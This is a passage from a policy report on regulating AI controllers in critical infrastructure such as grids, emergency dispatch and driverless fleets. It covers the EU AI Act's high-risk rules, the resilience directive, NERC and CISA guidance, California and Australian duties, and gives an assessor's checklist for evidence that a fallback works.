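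A similar breakdown of Gartner's forecast might start with the number of AI controllers that can act without approval. Suppose the G20 countries have 1,000, and 1 percent of them suffer a serious misconfiguration each year. If the fallback fails in a tenth of those cases and 1 percent of those failures spread nationwide, the chance of at least one national shutdown in two years is about 2 percent. If 10 percent of the failures spread, the chance is about 18 percent. All these inputs are invented, and the share of failures that spread is especially hard to measure because national collapses are rare. A utility can at least estimate how often its own fallback fails by repeatedly disconnecting the AI and counting the failures.

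## What the rules require and what evidence to ask for

Few laws require a utility to disconnect its AI and count how often the fallback fails. Binding rules mostly cover the loss of a control centre or a service, whatever the cause. Most documents on AI in infrastructure are voluntary or not yet in force. An assessor, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, therefore often has to ask for evidence that no rule requires.

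### The European Union: which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions an infrastructure system must meet to count as high-risk. It must be a safety component. It must help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or an electricity, gas, heating or water supply. And the government must have designated the organisation using it as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, so the same product can be high-risk at one utility but not at another that hasn't been designated.

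A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes software that only informs, organises or optimises. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the deadline for comments, so the final version may differ. The table gives examples from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

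| What the AI does | Draft classification | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | High-risk | It directly affects road safety |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | These are critical functions |
| Warns a grid control room of a likely outage | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
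| Forecasts electricity demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals | Not high-risk | It has no direct link to harm |

The anomaly detector and the outage warning are hard to tell apart. The Commission reasons that a mistaken warning doesn't create an outage. But a missed alarm can be worse than a false one, as FirstEnergy's operators found in 2003. The high-risk rules also wouldn't cover demand forecasts like those that fell short in Winter Storm Elliott, or the imbalance forecast, although the Commission accepts that an error in the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability. Forecasting is the most common use of AI on the grid, so much of the AI that matters in a storm will fall outside the Act's strictest rules.

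According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification under the draft, and linked AI systems or agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system. Counting them together should stop suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. But several of the exempt examples depend partly on an operator making the decision, so suppliers of advisory tools could argue that their tools are exempt too.

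The Act lists emergency dispatch separately, so AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances is high-risk even if it isn't a safety component. Retail ordering software isn't listed, and a utility's repair-crew tool probably falls outside the high-risk category too because it only organises work.

### What the AI Act asks of a fallback

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults in the system or its surroundings (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under the article, redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*). This wording allows a backup but doesn't clearly require one, so a supplier could argue that a single well-tested model is resilient enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*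 (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

The article also requires suppliers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they enter service. For example, a crew-dispatch tool that learns from what crews find gets few reports from districts where it seldom sends anyone, so it may keep underestimating the damage there.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Stopping the system may not be safe for a grid battery or an ambulance service, so the button should start the fallback. Organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, but the Act sets no minimum staffing level for the worst hour of a crisis.

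Suppliers must also write technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act and declare that it does, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. Suppliers of infrastructure safety components may do this assessment themselves, so the declaration is not independent evidence. A utility that builds its own agent for a high-risk purpose takes on the supplier's duties.

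None of these duties applies to infrastructure yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes its aim as simplifying the Act and reducing the regulatory burden. Missing technical standards were another reason, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was ready.

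Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs a controller in November 2027 could run it for years outside the Act. The utility would also have a reason to avoid any improvement big enough to end the exemption.

### What the Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds

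The directive covers disruption from any cause. EU governments had until 17 July 2026 to designate their critical entities. Within nine months of being notified of its designation, each entity must assess its risks, including those from its dependence on other sectors. It must also take measures to withstand and recover from disruption, and report significant incidents within 24 hours. For many organisations these duties will begin in the first half of 2027, several months before those of the AI Act. Operators of digital infrastructure mostly follow EU cybersecurity law instead.

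A demand forecast that is not high-risk under the AI Act still belongs in this risk assessment if its failure could interrupt supply. Although the directive sets no test for AI, it is therefore the better legal basis for asking a European utility about its fallback.

### The United States: binding grid standards, voluntary AI guidance

NERC's reliability standards become binding when FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standard closest to this subject, EOP-008, requires grid operators to have a plan for continuing without their main control centre. The backup needs its own data, communications and power, must not depend on the main centre, and must be fully working within two hours. Operators must test the plan every year, including running on the backup for at least two hours.

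Two other standards address failures like those described earlier. TOP-010 requires a monitor that warns operators when their alarm processor fails, as one did in Ohio in 2003. EOP-005 requires tests of black-start generators at least every three years.

These rules cover AI only indirectly. EOP-008 applies when a function is lost, so a forecast that arrives on time but is badly wrong doesn't trigger it. In the dispatch example, a two-hour test would have ended before the mast batteries ran out. NERC's standards cover the main transmission grid and larger power plants, but storm crews do much of their work on local lines that state regulators oversee.

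NERC has no reliability standard written specifically for AI in control rooms. In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, on Energy Central, the blogger Tom Alrich notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards neither allow nor forbid AI, because most were written before generative AI. He argues that they don't apply to a language model that advises an authorised operator, since the model itself can't affect the grid within 15 minutes. This is one expert's reading, and it is less convincing when the operator approves each recommendation within seconds.

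NERC's recent drafting has focused on data centres as electricity users. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes three proposed standards, open for comment until 18 September 2026, on connection studies, communication with grid operators, and the coordination of protection settings. NERC also proposes to register the owners and operators of large computing sites. This would bring them under its enforcement, which the alert of May 2026 did not do. None of these proposals would cover the software that a data centre runs for a utility. In August 2026 NERC's standards committee discontinued 12 projects of low or medium priority, including one on planning transmission for extreme weather, but it intends to reconsider them under a new process.

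CISA and its partners published joint guidance on AI in control systems in December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether and how to use it in a particular plant, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. Under the guidance, every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and an AI failure should not disrupt critical operations. The guidance also advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

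All of this is voluntary, as the document's disclaimer states, but a utility can make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract. CISA recommends that contracts require a supplier to disclose AI features and where the models run, and to tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice. Buyers should also ask whether the product works without a connection to the supplier's cloud.

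### California and Australia

After the San Francisco blackout, SFMTA asked the California Public Utilities Commission to work with the Department of Motor Vehicles on new conditions for driverless fleets. Companies would have to:

- write emergency plans that suit the size of the fleet and reflect how it performed in past emergencies;
- consult the affected public agencies on the drafts;
- give local authorities the number, length and location of stoppages on request;
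- test the plans with those agencies, in discussion exercises and, where requested, on the road;
- update the plans when the fleet or its service area grows.

These are the city's requests, not rules. Anyone checking a fleet's current duties should look for later decisions in the commission's rulemaking, R.25-08-013.

California's legislature had already imposed a narrower duty in 2024, through Assembly Bill 1777. From July 2026, emergency officials can send a driverless-car company a message to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This would help with cars that are still moving but not with those already stuck at a junction, so the city's request for tested plans would still matter.

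Australia, whose cybersecurity agency co-wrote the guidance with CISA, also has binding rules for infrastructure. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, operators in many sectors must keep a risk management programme that covers cyber, staff, supply-chain, physical and natural hazards. They must consider the risk of a stoppage or major slowdown of the service and the risks of remote access to control systems. Each operator's board approves an annual report on the programme, and the regulator can order an operator to correct serious deficiencies. Operators must also report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, but that duty concerns unauthorised interference, so they may not have to report a controller that fails without an attacker.

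### What falls between the rules

Regulators usually oversee one sector, but a storm affects several at once. In the dispatch example, the tool stopped working because telephone masts ran out of power. An energy regulator could inspect the dispatch room, but not the masts. The AI Act is also becoming more sectoral in places. The Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime and will put equivalent requirements into machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). This avoids duplicate rules for manufacturers, but an assessor has to know both laws. The EU's resilience directive requires risk assessments to include other sectors, which partly addresses the problem if the organisations compare their assessments.

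Regulators often have no authority over suppliers. NERC can penalise a utility for a failed backup, but not the cloud company that hosted it. The AI Act binds suppliers, but only for high-risk systems, and a supplier may not know that its customer is a designated critical entity. McCann FitzGerald notes that customers don't have to reveal this and can instead demand high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. If they make no such demand, the supplier may deliver a product without the required documentation.

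Incident data, such as Waymo's stoppage records, is often confidential. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims for such data. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a list of a grid's weak points would help an attacker and detailed records can reveal trade secrets. But a car stopped on a public road is already in public view, so the case for keeping stoppages secret is much weaker. For grids, regulators could share full records with emergency services and publish only totals.

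### Should the rules be binding?

The 2003 blackout is a strong argument for binding rules. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time, and investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005. Large blackouts are too rare to show how much this helped, but voluntary standards had not ensured compliance. Voluntary action is also least reliable when someone else bears the harm. A taxi company loses little when its car delays an ambulance, and a data centre that leaves the grid protects its own computers but harms its neighbours. SFMTA reports that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit.

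Alrich would go further and keep AI agents out of grid control altogether. He argues that nobody can fully audit a language model or be certain that it won't invent an emergency, and that the grid needs complete certainty. His doubts about auditing are reasonable, but no operator or conventional program offers complete certainty either. Engineers took weeks to find a fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software. A ban on language models that would open breakers on their own is easier to defend than a ban on every learned controller.

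Opponents of binding rules point to cost and delay. Documentation costs about the same for a small utility as for a large one, and companies are unsure how to comply with rules that arrive before the technical standards. Delay can also do harm if the new system is better. In the earlier example, storm repairs take 10 hours with a working AI, 12 with the fallback, and 40 if the AI fails unnoticed. If the AI fails unnoticed in one storm in 20, repairs average 11.5 hours, half an hour less than with the fallback. With one storm a year, a review that delays the AI by a year therefore adds an average of half an hour of repair time. If the review halves the failure rate, the average falls to 10.75 hours, which saves three quarters of an hour in every later storm. But if the review produces only paperwork, the delay has no benefit.

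The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a rule leads people to find and correct failures. A duty to test the fallback and report the results is most likely to do this. It needs no legal definition of AI, it covers conventional software too, and it doesn't have to delay a better model. But the minimum test must be demanding, because organisations tend to aim for whatever the rule specifies. If the rule requires a two-hour test, few will discover what happens in the fifth hour. Prior approval makes more sense for controllers that act without a person and can do damage within seconds.

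### A checklist for an assessor

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no checks, such as whether the supplier has documented the system's error rates and limits and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. These checks are a useful start, but a "yes" shows only that a document exists. The table lists common claims, the records that would support them, and signs that the claims are unsupported.

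| Claim | What to ask for | Sign that the claim is hollow |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI only advises" | Approval times and changed recommendations from the busiest hour of the last storm | Staff approved each one faster than anyone could check it |
| "It isn't high-risk under the AI Act" | A written classification, the date of first use and a log of design changes | The only reason given is that a person approves the output |
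| "It works in extreme weather" | Errors on the ten worst days, with proof that the model had not trained on them | The supplier offers only a yearly average |
| "We would notice a wrong output" | A drill in which someone secretly inserted a bad forecast, with the time staff took to react | The only warning comes from the AI itself |
| "The fallback takes over automatically" | Logs of live tests with frozen and delayed data | Every test was a clean shutdown |
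| "The backup is independent" | A dependency list for both systems and a record of their failures | Both need the same sign-in, data feed or telephone mast |
| "Operators can take over" | A timed drill at storm workload, with the night shift and no advance notice | Managers discussed the scenario around a table |
| "The supplier will support us" | The contract, and a record of a call outside office hours | The contract promises a reply on the next working day |
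| "Our fallback won't harm others" | Settings that the grid operator or emergency services have reviewed, and a joint exercise | The neighbours first learn of the settings from the assessor |
| "We learn from incidents" | Near misses from the last storm season and the changes that followed | The log is empty although the season was severe |

The assessor should choose some of the records instead of accepting the organisation's selection, for example by naming a past storm and asking for everything from that night. If the organisation refuses, citing confidentiality, the assessor can offer to read the records on site without taking copies. If no record exists, the organisation can usually run a first drill within a few weeks, and the assessor should ask to attend.
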